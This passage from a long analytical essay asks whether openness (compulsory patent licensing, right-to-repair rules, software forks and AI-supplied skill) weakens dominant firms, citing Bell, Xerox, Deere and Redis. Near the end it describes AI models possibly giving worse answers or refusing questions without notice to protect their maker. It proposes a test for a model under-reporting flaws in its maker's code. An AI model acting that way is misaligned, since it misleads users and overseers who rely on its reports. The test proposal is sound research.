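It also suggests that if large productivity gaps discourage newcomers, start-ups should have declined most in advanced technology, where ITIF expects the gaps to be widest. Instead, the decline was concentrated in retailing, and the number of technology-based start-ups rose from 116,000 in 2007 to 171,000 in 2016. This fits the model poorly, although ITIF acknowledges a decline in young information firms after 2000, which it attributes partly to the dot-com collapse.

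Finally, ITIF argues that leading companies may be ahead because they are better, in which case customers gain from their success. Akcigit and Ates acknowledge that other economists explain rising concentration this way. Both explanations could be true of the same company, since it can earn its lead through better products and then protect it with patents.

### German chemistry in American hands

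In the Akcigit and Ates model, a follower that learns from the leader catches up at once. American chemical companies took much longer to catch up. During the First World War, the US government seized thousands of German-owned patents under the Trading with the Enemy Act, and American firms could then license them.

Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena studied the consequences in *Compulsory Licensing* (2012). They used nearly 130,000 chemical patents to compare narrow fields where Americans could license a German invention with similar fields where they could not. Patenting by American inventors rose by about 20% more in the fields with licences. Watzinger and colleagues consider their 17% consistent with this result. That is somewhat reassuring because the two studies cover different industries and periods.

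Most of the effect appeared only after several years. The patents described the chemistry but often left out what a manufacturer needed to know to produce a dye reliably and cheaply. Even with access to the patents, Du Pont recruited chemists from German companies to help it make dyes.

Like the Bell study, this one measured invention. German producers did lose their dominance of the American dye market, but licensing was not the only cause, since the war had cut off their exports and high tariffs later kept many of them out. The domestic industry that replaced them was not especially competitive, and a few large companies, including Du Pont, soon led it.

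### Furnaces and pumping engines

Some industries have shared knowledge without a government requiring it. The economic historian Robert Allen described one in *Collective Invention* (1983). From the 1850s to the 1870s, ironmakers in the Cleveland district of north-east England shared the designs and performance of their new blast furnaces in conversation and in papers to engineering societies. When one firm found that a slightly taller furnace or a hotter blast of air saved fuel, the next firm to build a furnace could go a little further. Over about two decades, furnaces grew from around 50 feet tall to 80 feet or more, and the blast temperature rose from about 600°F to 1,400°F.

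Allen thought the firms had several reasons to share. Engineers gained a reputation by sharing their designs, which were hard to keep secret anyway. Some ironmakers also owned deposits of the local ore, which became more valuable when anyone in the district learned to smelt it more cheaply. This last reason resembles the strategy of giving away a product to raise the value of a scarce asset that is used with it.

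Alessandro Nuvolari's *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2004) describes a similar practice among the engineers who built steam engines to pump water out of Cornish mines. James Watt's patent on the separate condenser had let his firm, Boulton & Watt, charge mine owners a third of the value of the fuel they saved. The firm had also used the patent to stop local engineers from building improved engines.

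Watt's steam engine patent expired in 1800, leaving others free to copy his design, but efficiency seems to have fallen for about a decade as Boulton & Watt's staff left Cornwall and mines neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report, later known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which listed each engine's design, its engineer and the amount of water it raised per bushel of coal. The report let mine owners see whose engines worked best and helped engineers understand why. By the early 1840s, average engine efficiency had more than tripled.

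Both histories are about efficiency, not concentration. They are also weak evidence that sharing reduces concentration, because low concentration could easily have led to the sharing. Each district already had many firms, and none could profit much from keeping a small improvement secret. The Cornish case is a better argument for openness, because the patent's expiry ended one firm's power to charge for other people's engines and block them. Even there, users gained most after someone began to collect and publish results.

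### The independent telephone companies

Long before 1956, Bell lost the protection of Alexander Graham Bell's two basic telephone patents, which expired in 1893 and 1894. Over the following years, thousands of independent telephone companies and farmers' cooperatives started up. Many served small towns and rural areas that Bell had ignored. They could buy equipment from new manufacturers that did not depend on Bell, and in many towns they competed with Bell directly. Bell cut its rates in response. By 1907 the independents had about half of the country's telephones.

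This is an unusually large loss of market share for a company that had a legal monopoly 13 years earlier. But a telephone is more useful when it can reach more people, and Bell generally refused to connect competitors to its lines. In towns with two networks, many businesses had to pay for two telephones. In *Universal Service* (1997), the historian Milton Mueller argues that this refusal spurred both sides to extend their networks quickly, so it may have helped telephones spread even though it inconvenienced users.

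Bell's advantage was greatest in long-distance calls. It had the only network that covered much of the country, and it held newer patents on equipment that carried a voice further. It also had the money to buy competitors, and bought many.

Under threat of an antitrust suit, AT&T promised in 1913 to connect independents to its long-distance lines and to stop buying direct competitors without approval. This promise, the Kingsbury Commitment, protected the remaining independents but also helped turn them from competitors into companies that each served their own territory and depended on Bell for calls beyond it. In 1921 Congress made mergers between competing telephone companies easier, and over the next few decades Bell regained most of what it had lost. In 1956 it held 85% of local facilities, far above its share in 1907.

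### When shared knowledge brought in lasting rivals

Access to customers seems to have mattered most. Japanese copier makers could sell to any office once Xerox's patents stopped blocking them, while makers of telephone equipment had to wait until Bell's operating companies were free to buy from them. The independent telephone companies found customers in places Bell had neglected, but could not offer them access to Bell's network.

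The newcomers also needed complementary assets, which may be why the Bell and Xerox studies differ on who benefits. A small firm can use a free patent to invent a new component or instrument, but making and selling copiers requires factories and a sales organisation, which Canon and Ricoh already had. Opening up an established market may therefore replace one large company with several, which can be considerably better for buyers but gives small firms little opportunity.

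Permission to use an idea was rarely enough. Companies learned about transistors partly by visiting a factory, about dyes partly by hiring people, and about pumping engines by comparing published results. An order that frees patents but provides no such way to learn may take years to have much effect, and by then the leader may have moved on to a newer technology.

For concentration to stay lower, rivals also had to remain independent. Expired patents and free licences don't stop a leader from buying the companies that use them or refusing to connect with those companies. The independent telephone companies rose and declined over several decades, so the fall in Xerox's share over five years can't establish that concentration was permanently lower. A lasting reduction does seem likely in Xerox's case, because the Japanese entrants were large companies with other businesses and Xerox could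 not easily have bought them.

These conditions come from a handful of cases, and someone else could have chosen different ones. A better test would follow many industries in which important patents expired or a court ordered their owner to license them. IBM and RCA, for example, accepted compulsory licensing within two years of Bell. For each industry, researchers would need every large firm's market share and prices from about ten years before the change to at least twenty years after it, and a record of which newcomers the leader bought. They could then compare leaders that controlled the route to customers with leaders that did not. Leaders' shares should fall in both groups if openness reduces concentration by itself, but mainly where rivals could already reach customers if the sceptics are right.

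Testing the Akcigit and Ates model would require a direct measure of diffusion, such as the number of years between a leader's first use of a production method and its use by half of the other firms in the industry. The United States created a specialised court for patent appeals in 1982, and Watzinger and colleagues cite work that links the court to broader and stronger rights for patent holders. If stronger patents slowed diffusion and slower diffusion raised concentration, diffusion should have slowed more and concentration should have risen more in industries that rely heavily on patents, such as drugs, than in industries that rely mostly on secrecy.

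## Does the right to repair, modify and copy weaken dominant firms?

Bell's free patents were of little use to anyone who wanted to sell telephones to Bell's subscribers, because Bell decided what subscribers could attach to its lines. Bell eventually lost that control through two disputes over accessories.

### Connecting other companies' telephones

The Hush-A-Phone was a small cup with no electrical parts that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby would hear less of the call. AT&T's tariff (the terms it filed with its regulator) forbade customers to attach anything the telephone company had not supplied, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sided with AT&T. In November 1956 a federal appeals court overruled the FCC, holding that subscribers could use their telephones in any reasonable way that benefited them and did not harm the public.

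AT&T continued to ban electrical connections. Thomas Carter's device, the Carterfone, used sound instead. The user put a telephone handset in a cradle, which relayed voices to and from a two-way radio. AT&T objected anyway, and in 1968 the FCC struck down the rule AT&T had relied on. Telephone companies could still protect the network from harmful equipment, but they could no longer exclude a device just because someone else had made it.

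AT&T then allowed other companies' equipment on its lines only through a protective device that customers had to get from the telephone company. This made every competing product more expensive and less convenient than Bell's. In the second half of the 1970s, the FCC replaced this requirement with a registration scheme. Once a manufacturer showed that its equipment met published technical limits, customers could plug it into a standard socket. Newcomers therefore waited most of a decade after winning the right to connect before they could use it cheaply.

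Once customers could attach other companies' equipment to the network, Bell lost much of the equipment market. Northern Telecom, Rolm and Mitel sold computerised switchboards to offices, and households that had always rented telephones from Bell began buying them in shops. Answering machines, fax machines and modems also spread, and modems let subscribers reach computer services that Bell did not run. Both the attachment rules and the break-up of the Bell System in 1984 contributed to these changes.

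The 1968 Carterfone decision let customers plug their own telephones into AT&T's network, but AT&T kept the network, and the decision did not help companies that wanted to carry calls. Sixteen years later, in 1984, AT&T still collected about 90% of American long-distance revenue. Its share fell to roughly half by the mid-1990s, after the government had separated it from the local telephone companies and made those companies connect AT&T's competitors on equal terms.

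### Software locks and paired parts

AT&T had to find and threaten customers who broke its rules, but a manufacturer can now build its rules into the product. In part pairing, a machine's main computer stores the serial number or cryptographic identity of each important component. When someone fits a replacement, even a genuine one from an identical machine, the computer doesn't recognise it and disables the part or some of its functions. The repair works only after someone with the manufacturer's software registers the new part. Pairing can deter thieves who strip machines for parts, but it also lets the manufacturer decide who may finish a repair.

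An owner with enough skill might break the lock, but US law restricts this. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including the software in a tractor. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. Owners of cars and tractors have had one for repair since 2015, and later rules let them hire someone to do the work. The current exemptions last until 2027.

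The exemptions let owners break a lock, but the statute separately forbids making or selling tools to do it, and the Librarian can't waive that ban. Almost no owners could break a lock without help, and the few who know how can't lawfully sell the tools to everyone else. This undercuts premise 5 of the case for openness, that changes made by a skilled minority reach other people cheaply.

### What governments have required

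In 2021 the FTC sent Congress *Nixing the Fix*, which examined the reasons manufacturers give for restricting repair, such as safety and computer security, and found little evidence for most of them. The report had no legal force, but that summer the commissioners voted unanimously to bring more cases against unlawful restrictions.

State legislatures went further. Massachusetts required car makers to share repair information in 2012, and an industry agreement extended this to the whole country from the 2018 model year. Colorado's law on farm equipment took effect in January 2024. New York, Minnesota, California, Oregon, Washington and Texas have passed laws on consumer electronics, and the Texas law applies from September 2026. Oregon was the first state to forbid part pairing that stops a replacement part from working. A state can make a manufacturer supply a tool, but it can't suspend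 the federal ban on selling tools that break digital locks.

The European Union's repair directive, which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, requires manufacturers to repair listed products for a reasonable price after the guarantee has expired. The list includes washing machines, refrigerators and phones, but not tractors. Manufacturers may not use contracts, hardware or software to obstruct repair unless they have a legitimate reason, which can include protecting intellectual property. The duty to repair helps customers whose products break, but it can leave the manufacturer as the main repairer.

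### What Deere gave up

Deere initially relied on promises, pledging in a 2023 agreement with farmers' representatives to provide access to its tools and to the codes that a machine needs after a repair. According to iFixit's *Deere Promised Farmers the Right to Repair*, a machine without such a code could get stuck in "limp mode", in which it barely works. A month after the agreement took effect, U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Service Obstructor* (2023) compared the farmers' and dealers' versions of Deere's program and found that the dealers' version still did more. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reports that such agreements had few or no means of enforcement.

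In July 2025, six months after the FTC sued, Deere launched a better repair program for owners, PRO Service. In AgriTechTomorrow's *John Deere Launches Enhanced Digital Self-Repair Tool* (2025), a Deere vice president presented it as a sign of the company's longstanding commitment to customers. The timing suggests that the lawsuit also contributed. Ferguson had objected to the timing of the suit because he thought it disrupted talks that could have helped farmers sooner, so a negotiated settlement might have produced a similar program.

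The proposed order of July 2026 covers the functions that mattered most in the dispute. Owners and independent mechanics will be able to pair new electronic parts and restart a machine after an emissions fault has shut it down. By the end of 2026 they should be able to reprogram a machine without an internet connection. Deere must offer them any new repair tool once more than half of its American dealer locations have it, and tell dealers not to retaliate against customers who use it. The order gains the force of law only when a judge signs it, and in late July the FTC still listed the case as pending. Deere has agreed to comply in the meantime.

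Deere may charge for all this on "fair and reasonable" terms. The FTC's proposed order lists seven factors for judging a price, including what dealers pay, what the tool costs Deere to provide, what other manufacturers charge and what farmers can afford. CropLife's *Smarter Repairs, Less Downtime* gives approximate yearly prices of $195 per machine for owners and $5,995 for an independent repair shop. The older program offered less and cost a farmer $3,160 in its first year, which is more than an owner now pays for up to 16 machines.

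Few people seem to use Deere's PRO Service so far. Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quotes a Wired report that the program had about a thousand daily users after a year, in a country with some 1.8 million farms. The comparison may understate the program's popularity, because many farms own no large Deere machine and nobody repairs a tractor every day. If each customer opened the program on ten days a year, a thousand daily users would mean about 36,500 customers. Even so, Wired found that Deere was struggling to make customers aware of the program.

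Deere also settled a class action by farmers for $99 million, without admitting wrongdoing. Farmers who paid dealers for repairs to large equipment since January 2018 can claim until 31 December 2026 (Levine, 2026, *John Deere $99M Right-to-Repair Settlement*). According to a court document that Tsai's sources cite, the fund amounts to between 26% and 53% of the overcharges. That implies total overcharges of roughly $190 million to $380 million over about eight years, compared with a profit of about $5 billion in Deere's 2025 financial year alone.

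Deere keeps its position in the market for machines, and nothing in the order makes it easier to build a rival tractor. *Deere Right To Repair FTC Complaint* (2023), a petition on behalf of farmers, says Deere makes more than half of the large tractors and combines sold in the United States. Deere also remains the only source of the repair program. Car and truck makers give independent toolmakers the information they need to write their own diagnostic programs, as the FTC pointed out when it sued, but the order grants access only to owners and repair shops. A mechanic who finds a fault nobody has seen before must still wait for Deere to investigate it and publish a solution.

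### How a manufacturer might respond on price

Suppose a repair law reduces what a farmer expects to spend on repairs over a tractor's life from $60,000 to $45,000. The tractor is now worth $15,000 more to anyone buying it new, so a manufacturer without competitors could raise its price by as much as $15,000 and take back the whole saving. People who already own the tractor would keep their saving, because the manufacturer can't raise the price of a machine they have already bought.

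The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right to Repair* predicts that manufacturers will respond this way. Jin, Yang and Zhu show in *Right to Repair* that they might also do the opposite. In their model, a single manufacturer sells a product that lasts up to two periods. If it fails after the first, the owner can scrap it, pay the manufacturer to repair it or have it repaired independently. Owners can also sell used products, including repaired ones. A repair law makes independent repair cheaper.

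Repair affects the manufacturer's profit in two ways. Buyers will pay more for a product that they can keep going or resell, but every repaired product also competes with a new one. Which effect matters more depends on how much the product costs to make compared with what people will pay for it:

- **Cheap to make.** The manufacturer would like customers to replace broken products. When independent repair gets cheaper, it cuts the price of new ones so that repair still isn't worthwhile. Customers gain, but more products end up as waste.
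- **Moderately expensive to make.** The manufacturer cuts its price at first. Once independent repair is cheap enough, this strategy leaves too little profit on each sale, so the manufacturer switches to a higher price with free repair. Customers can then be worse off than before the law.
- **Very expensive to make.** The manufacturer already repairs products free, because this lets it charge more for them. The law changes nothing.

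If the manufacturer can also choose how durable to make the product, it may respond to cheaper repair by making it wear out sooner. Customers could then be worse off even though the price has fallen.

Jin, Yang and Zhu suggest that tractors may belong to the middle group, but the model fits Deere only loosely. The model has no competing manufacturers, whereas Deere has at least two large competitors, which could limit a price rise by Deere if they did not raise their own prices. In the main version of the model, nobody uses independent repair, and it matters only as a threat to the manufacturer. Jin, Yang and Zhu did not calibrate the model to a real market, so it shows that a repair law could harm buyers but not how often this happens.

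Few measurements exist that could settle this question. For Deere, the closest is the overcharge estimate from the class action, but experts produced it for the lawsuit, and it covers prices before the settlement. Independent garages have had access to car makers' repair information for years, which shows that this is workable. It is harder to say how much drivers have saved, because cars and repair tools changed over the same period.

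### Three forks and the companies that paid for them

Open source software gives users a stronger option than repair, because the licence lets them start a fork, which is a separate version built from the same code. Three companies tested this between 2021 and 2024 by restricting the licences of programs that many businesses relied on. The programs were Elasticsearch, which searches large collections of text and records, Terraform, which sets up servers and networks from written descriptions, and Redis, which holds data in memory so that websites can fetch it quickly.

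Cloud companies and other firms sold services based on the programs, and the owners each complained that these firms contributed too little in return. The new licences barred others from selling certain competing services. But a licence change applies only to new versions, so in each case other companies forked the last open version.

| Program and owner | Licence restricted | Fork | Who paid for the fork | What the owner did next |
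|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch (Elastic) | January 2021 | OpenSearch | Mainly Amazon, later joined by companies such as SAP and Uber | Added an open source licence in 2024 |
| Terraform (HashiCorp) | August 2023 | OpenTofu | Spacelift, env0, Harness, Scalr and Gruntwork | Still had the restrictions when IBM completed its purchase of the company in 2025 |
| Redis (Redis) | March 2024 | Valkey | Amazon, Google, Oracle and others | Added an open source licence in May 2025 |

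The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts shared software projects, now oversees all three forks, so no single backer can restrict the licence as the original owners did.

Elastic and Redis both added the Affero GPL, a copyleft licence that also covers online services, as an additional licence. Redis did so within 14 months of Valkey's launch, very probably in part because it had lost its largest users. Elastic took more than three years. Its founder, Shay Banon, said in 2024 that the original licence change had worked, because Amazon was by then committed to its own fork and customers no longer confused the two products. By his account, Elastic reopened its code because it had less to fear from Amazon, rather than because it had given in.

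Money mattered because a business can't safely run its website on a program nobody maintains. Someone has to fix security flaws within days, test each new version and answer customers' questions for as long as anyone uses the fork. Amazon and Google could pay engineers to do this from their cloud profits. They also already had customers. Amazon could offer Valkey on the same page as Redis, and in October 2024 it priced one version of its Valkey service 20% below Redis and another 33% below.

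OpenTofu's backers were much smaller, but several of them sold products built around Terraform and could have lost their business without a fork. Together they promised enough money to employ a team of full-time engineers for several years. HashiCorp did not reverse its decision, though three cases are too few to show that richer backers would have made it do so. A program with many small users but no large business that depends on it may never be forked, even if its licence allows it.

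None of the owners collapsed in these cases. Elastic's yearly revenue rose from about $610 million when it changed its licence to nearly $1.5 billion four years later, and IBM paid $6.4 billion for HashiCorp. The owners did lose the ability to impose new terms on every user of their programs, which is a real limit on their control over users. It's less clear that the forks reduced market power overall. When Elastic and Redis tried to set terms for Amazon, a far larger company, the right to copy protected Amazon by letting it keep selling their software without paying them.

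### When a device won't run the fork

Anyone can install Valkey, because an ordinary server will run whatever its owner loads onto it. Many consumer devices and farm machines, however, check whether the manufacturer has approved their software. The manufacturer signs each approved version with a secret cryptographic key, and a small program in the device's permanent memory checks the signature at startup. Changing even one character of the software makes the signature invalid, and the device then won't start or starts without some of its functions.

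A manufacturer can comply fully with a copyleft licence and still prevent owners from running modified software on their devices. Version 2 of the GNU General Public License, which covers Linux, requires a company that distributes the program to supply its source code. The maker of the TiVo video recorder did so, but the recorder would run only approved code. Owners could use an altered copy on another machine, but not on their own recorder.

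Version 3, published in 2007, closes part of this gap. A company that sells a consumer product must also supply whatever owners need to install a modified version, including keys. But the requirement covers only products for personal or household use, so it probably excludes large tractors. The developers of Linux, the most important copyleft program in such devices, also kept version 2. Their leader, Linus Torvalds, thought a software licence should not control how people design hardware.

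A manufacturer may not comply even with the older terms. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces copyleft licences, accused Deere in 2023 of failing to supply source code that farmers were entitled to. Complete source code would still not have let farmers alter their tractors' software if the tractors ran only software that Deere had signed.

### Protecting customers and losing the market

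These rights have most helped people who already own or depend on a product. Telephone subscribers could choose their own equipment, farmers should soon be able to finish more repairs without a dealer, and businesses that used Redis did not have to accept its new licence. The rights limit a firm's control over its users and its market power in whatever is sold alongside the main product. However, AT&T, Deere and Amazon kept the part of the business that was hardest to copy.

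A repair right might even strengthen a dominant manufacturer. Some farmers presumably avoid Deere because they fear depending on its dealers for repairs. If the order removes that fear, Deere could sell more tractors while earning less from each repair. A stable or rising market share for Deere would count against the claim that repair rights reduce concentration, but it would not prove that the order had failed if repairs became cheaper and faster.

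Researchers could test both effects unusually well with the Deere order, because it lasts ten years and covers farm equipment but not the construction and forestry machines that Deere also makes. They could collect invoices for the same repairs on both kinds of machine, from several years before 2025 until the order ends, and record the price, who did the work and how long the owner waited. They could also compare Deere with its competitors in farm equipment, at least until those competitors open their own repair tools. Comparing states would be less informative, because Deere offers its program nationally, including in states without a repair law.

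The researchers would also need the prices of new and used machines and each manufacturer's share of new sales. If repairs become cheaper and Deere's new machines don't become more expensive than its competitors', the order will have helped buyers as well as existing owners. If the prices of new machines rise by about as much as expected repair bills fall, only people who owned a machine before the change will have saved money. If Deere's share of new sales falls well below the level expected from its sales of construction machines and the state of the farm economy, that would be the first good evidence from this industry that a right to repair can reduce a dominant firm's market share.

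## How many people need technical skill, and does AI supply it?

Most people never repair a tractor, read source code or start a fork, and no repair law is likely to change that. Premise 5 of the case for openness is that a skilled minority can still protect everyone else, because their changes spread easily. Whether this is true depends less on the number of skilled people than on what they can do for others.

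### How large the minority has to be

Suppose 100 owners need a repair that costs a dealer $100 to do. Six could do it themselves, and will if the dealer charges more than $150. The other 94 have no alternative and would pay up to $200. The dealer makes a profit of $5,000 by charging $150 and keeping all 100 customers, but $9,400 by charging $200 and losing the six, so their skill doesn't lower the price for the rest. Charging $150 would be more profitable only if more than half of the owners had the skill. But if one of the six opens a workshop that charges $150 and has time for everyone, the dealer can't charge more than that without losing every customer.

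Repairers for hire can therefore protect many people, as long as they can get tools, parts and information. But each repairer can take on only so much work, and customers have to tell a good mechanic from a bad one. An owner who can't tell may pay the dealer's price because of the dealer's reputation.

A million people can install a fix that one programmer shares. A shared fix fails when the device rejects unapproved software, when nobody maintains the fix, or when users can't tell it from malicious software.

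Experts who inspect a product can help people who have never heard of them, but they need access to the product and funding for work that mostly benefits strangers.

Voters need the least technical skill. Legislators who couldn't fix a tractor have passed repair laws after farmers and mechanics explained the problem. Voters and legislators still have to decide whom to believe when a mechanic disputes a manufacturer's claim that a software lock is for safety and says it is for profit. Few people will change their vote over access to fault codes, but the manufacturer may care enough to lobby for years.

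### How many people modify products

*Comparing Business and Household Sector Innovation in Consumer Products* (von Hippel, de Jong and Flowers, 2010) reports the first national survey of its kind, which asked 1,173 British adults whether they had created or modified a product for their own use in the previous three years. Thirty-one percent said they had. The researchers then excluded work that people did for their jobs, homemade versions of things already on sale, and claims with nothing new in them, such as installing an upgrade. That left 104 people. After weighting to match the population, the researchers estimated that 6.1% of adults, or nearly 2.9 million people, had created or modified a product.

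Most projects were small. People spent an average of 4.8 days and £101 on their latest one, and only 14% involved software. One person rewired a washing machine's timer so that the machine would only spin. People with a technical or scientific education were much more likely to have innovated (12.0%, compared with 4.7% of everyone else). Money may matter too, since *Household sector innovation in China* found that people with higher incomes innovated more often and that their innovations spread more often.

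A third of the British innovators shared the details of what they had made, and 17% knew of someone else who had adopted it. Since innovators were 6.1% of adults, this suggests that about 1% of adults had recently made something new that someone else adopted. That is nearly half a million people, which would be plenty if each could reach thousands of others through a download, but not if each helped only one neighbour. The survey didn't record how far the innovations spread.

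Because von Hippel and colleagues were studying novelty, their screening also removed the people who matter most for market power, those who had built a substitute for a product on sale. Each substitute may take a sale from the company that makes the product. They counted 163 respondents who had reported such a substitute, or 14% of the sample, although the sample contained too many men and graduates to give a national figure. Most of the remaining innovations were too unusual for a company to bother making. They gave people more control over their own possessions but probably took few customers from any company.

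### Skill and growth in the Industrial Revolution

Economic historians have asked whether industrialisation depended on what most people knew or on the skills of a few. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) compares the growth of English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high, while literacy, banks and nearby coal explained little. An earlier version showed this for textiles across 41 counties. Mokyr gives apprenticeship much of the credit, because it trained the millwrights, instrument-makers and engineers who turned inventors' drawings and models into working machines. Much of what they knew was presumably tacit, so publishing the drawings would not have replaced their skill.

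In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2015) measured knowledge in 193 French cities using a list of more than 7,000 subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, an eighteenth-century compendium of science and technology. Cities with more subscribers for their size grew faster once industrialisation began, but cities with higher literacy did not. They argue that ordinary workers' skills raise output from the machines a city already has, while a knowledgeable elite brings in new ones.

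Both studies suggest that a small number of people with the right knowledge can change a whole region's economy. But they measure growth, not the distribution of power. A county's textile output could have risen under dozens of competing mill owners or under two who set everyone's wages. The French evidence gives some reason to doubt that the knowledge spread power, because many readers of the *Encyclopédie* were already powerful. Anyone who could pay could read it, but many subscribers were noblemen and administrators, as Squicciarini and Voigtländer write on VoxEU.

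### What AI lets untrained people do

AI coding tools let people describe the software they want instead of writing it. PYMNTS's *She Couldn't Find the Right App, So She Had AI Build It* gives the example of Stoop, which combines more than 10 million lines of public data to let New York renters look up a building's record of violations and pest complaints. No large property site had offered this. Stoop resembles the innovations in the British survey, except that anyone can use it without building their own version.

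AI could also make it much cheaper to copy established products. Two AI systems could replace the two groups of engineers in clean-room design, the method behind the first clone of IBM's PC. If they did it reliably, copyright would protect software companies less, and a small group could afford to maintain a fork. But if the original code was in a model's training data, a court might not accept the new version as independent. AI also can't supply a manufacturer's secret signing key or a network of dealers. And a dominant company could copy a newcomer's program just as cheaply, and it would already have the customers.

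So far, experienced programmers seem to have gained the most. *Who is using AI to code* (2026), published in *Science*, estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and has raised programmers' quarterly output by 3.6%. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, yet only the experienced ones became more productive. The study came out in early 2026, so its data predate the most capable current tools. It also covers people who already write code, so it provides little evidence about those who couldn't write any before.

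An AI agent can close the gap between novices and experts on a single short task. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computing students built a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used an agent, an AI system that edited their code directly. Others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. Among students using the chatbot, those who knew more about web programming did better, but with the agent, novices' websites were as accurate as experts'.

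### What people learn when AI does the work

The students then answered questions about their own code. Those who had used the agent scored much lower, and the novices among them understood less than the experts. Everyone then had to add features without the agent. Agent users did only slightly better, although they started with better websites. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the chatbot did better. Even so, students preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

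In an earlier experiment, described in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 professional and freelance programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a Python library they had never used. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, while the others had only instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

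The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which the researchers report as a 17% difference, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging. During the tasks, the typical programmer without AI had run into three errors and had to work out their causes, compared with one error for the typical programmer with AI.

How people used the assistant went with large differences in what they learned:

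| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
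| Had it write the code, then asked how it worked | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The same pattern appears in larger trials, with the same weakness. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems, let some of them use AI, and removed it without warning for the last three. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who had never had it. That gap is probably inflated, because the rule for excluding weak participants worked better in the group without AI. In a replication with 585 people that fixed this, those who had used AI solved 71% and those who hadn't solved 77%. People who said they had mostly asked for answers solved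 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI.

AI can also improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, includes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts.

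Working programmers describe a similar trade-off. Most of the 13 junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought they learned faster but less deeply with AI, and some had made it a rule not to use code they didn't understand. Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that when they used AI, they had less control over their programs' design and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported practically no change in how much they found and fixed bugs.

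The experiments measured learning over minutes or days, so they don't show what happens over a career. Some of the lost skills may also stop mattering, as mental arithmetic did for many people. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says people will still need other skills to catch AI's errors and oversee its work. That may not take many people, but today's experts learned largely by doing the work that beginners now give to AI.

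### When authors don't understand their own results

Mathematical research already has this problem. The committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems "without the need for the authors to understand the problem". Such authors probably couldn't answer questions about their work or say what to study next.

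For its 2027 meeting, STOC therefore requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which a human author explains each paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The 99-person committee also limited authors to five papers each. It expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions and received 1,665, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

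A paper can be correct even if its authors don't understand it, and a computer can check a formal proof, but someone still has to decide which results matter and what follows from them. All 1,665 papers are public, but expert attention is now scarce, so a company with many specialists or a lot of compute can use far more of them than a university department can. Reviewers may use AI with the authors' consent, which relieves the shortage but makes reviewers depend partly on AI companies.

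### Checking an AI company with skill rented from it

A farmer who asks a commercial AI model about a fault in a Deere tractor gets help from a company with no obvious interest in Deere's repair income. Skill supplied by AI may be nearly as good a check on most firms as the farmer's own. It is a much less dependable check on the company that sells it, which can raise the price, refuse certain questions, withdraw the service or give worse answers without telling anyone. Hugging Face has already encountered such refusals, and a policy on competitors that Anthropic has since withdrawn allowed for worse answers without notice.

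Price alone can affect how much checking people do. AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. The professional developers in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) considered token costs when deciding which work to give to AI, which model to use and whether to accept its code. Those who checked the code incompletely tended to lose their understanding of it, though shared team conventions helped some follow code they hadn't written. Customers who lose that understanding are poorly placed to object when an AI company changes its terms.

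Competition between AI companies helps because a customer can use one company's model to examine another's product. This should work well when the companies are rivals on the point at issue, but badly when they share an interest, such as defeating a law that would bind them all. A supplier cannot change or withdraw an open model that users run on their own machines, but those users must still be able to recognise a wrong answer.

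Researchers could test whether a company's AI model is biased in the company's favor. They would plant flaws in a set of programs, tell the model in some trials that the company wrote them and in others that a competitor did, and count how many flaws it reported. If the model missed more flaws or refused more often when it was told theXompany wrote the programs, nobody should rely on it to audit the company. Equal results would be reassuring only for the version tested, since the company could change the model once it had something to hide.

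Testing for dependence would require a longer trial. Organisations that had used one company's AI for a year could agree to lose it for a week at an unannounced time. Some would switch to a competitor's model and others would work without AI. Researchers would plant a fault in each organisation's software and time the repair. If switching to a competitor's model restored normal speed within a day or two, the original supplier would have little power over its customers. If it didn't, researchers could compare organisations with different numbers of staff who still regularly worked without AI, and look for the smallest number that made recovery quick.

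## Does widely held knowledge limit states and armies?

The case for openness needs separate evidence where power rests on force, because people can't switch armies the way a customer who distrusts one AI company may be able to switch to another.

### Orwell on cheap and costly weapons

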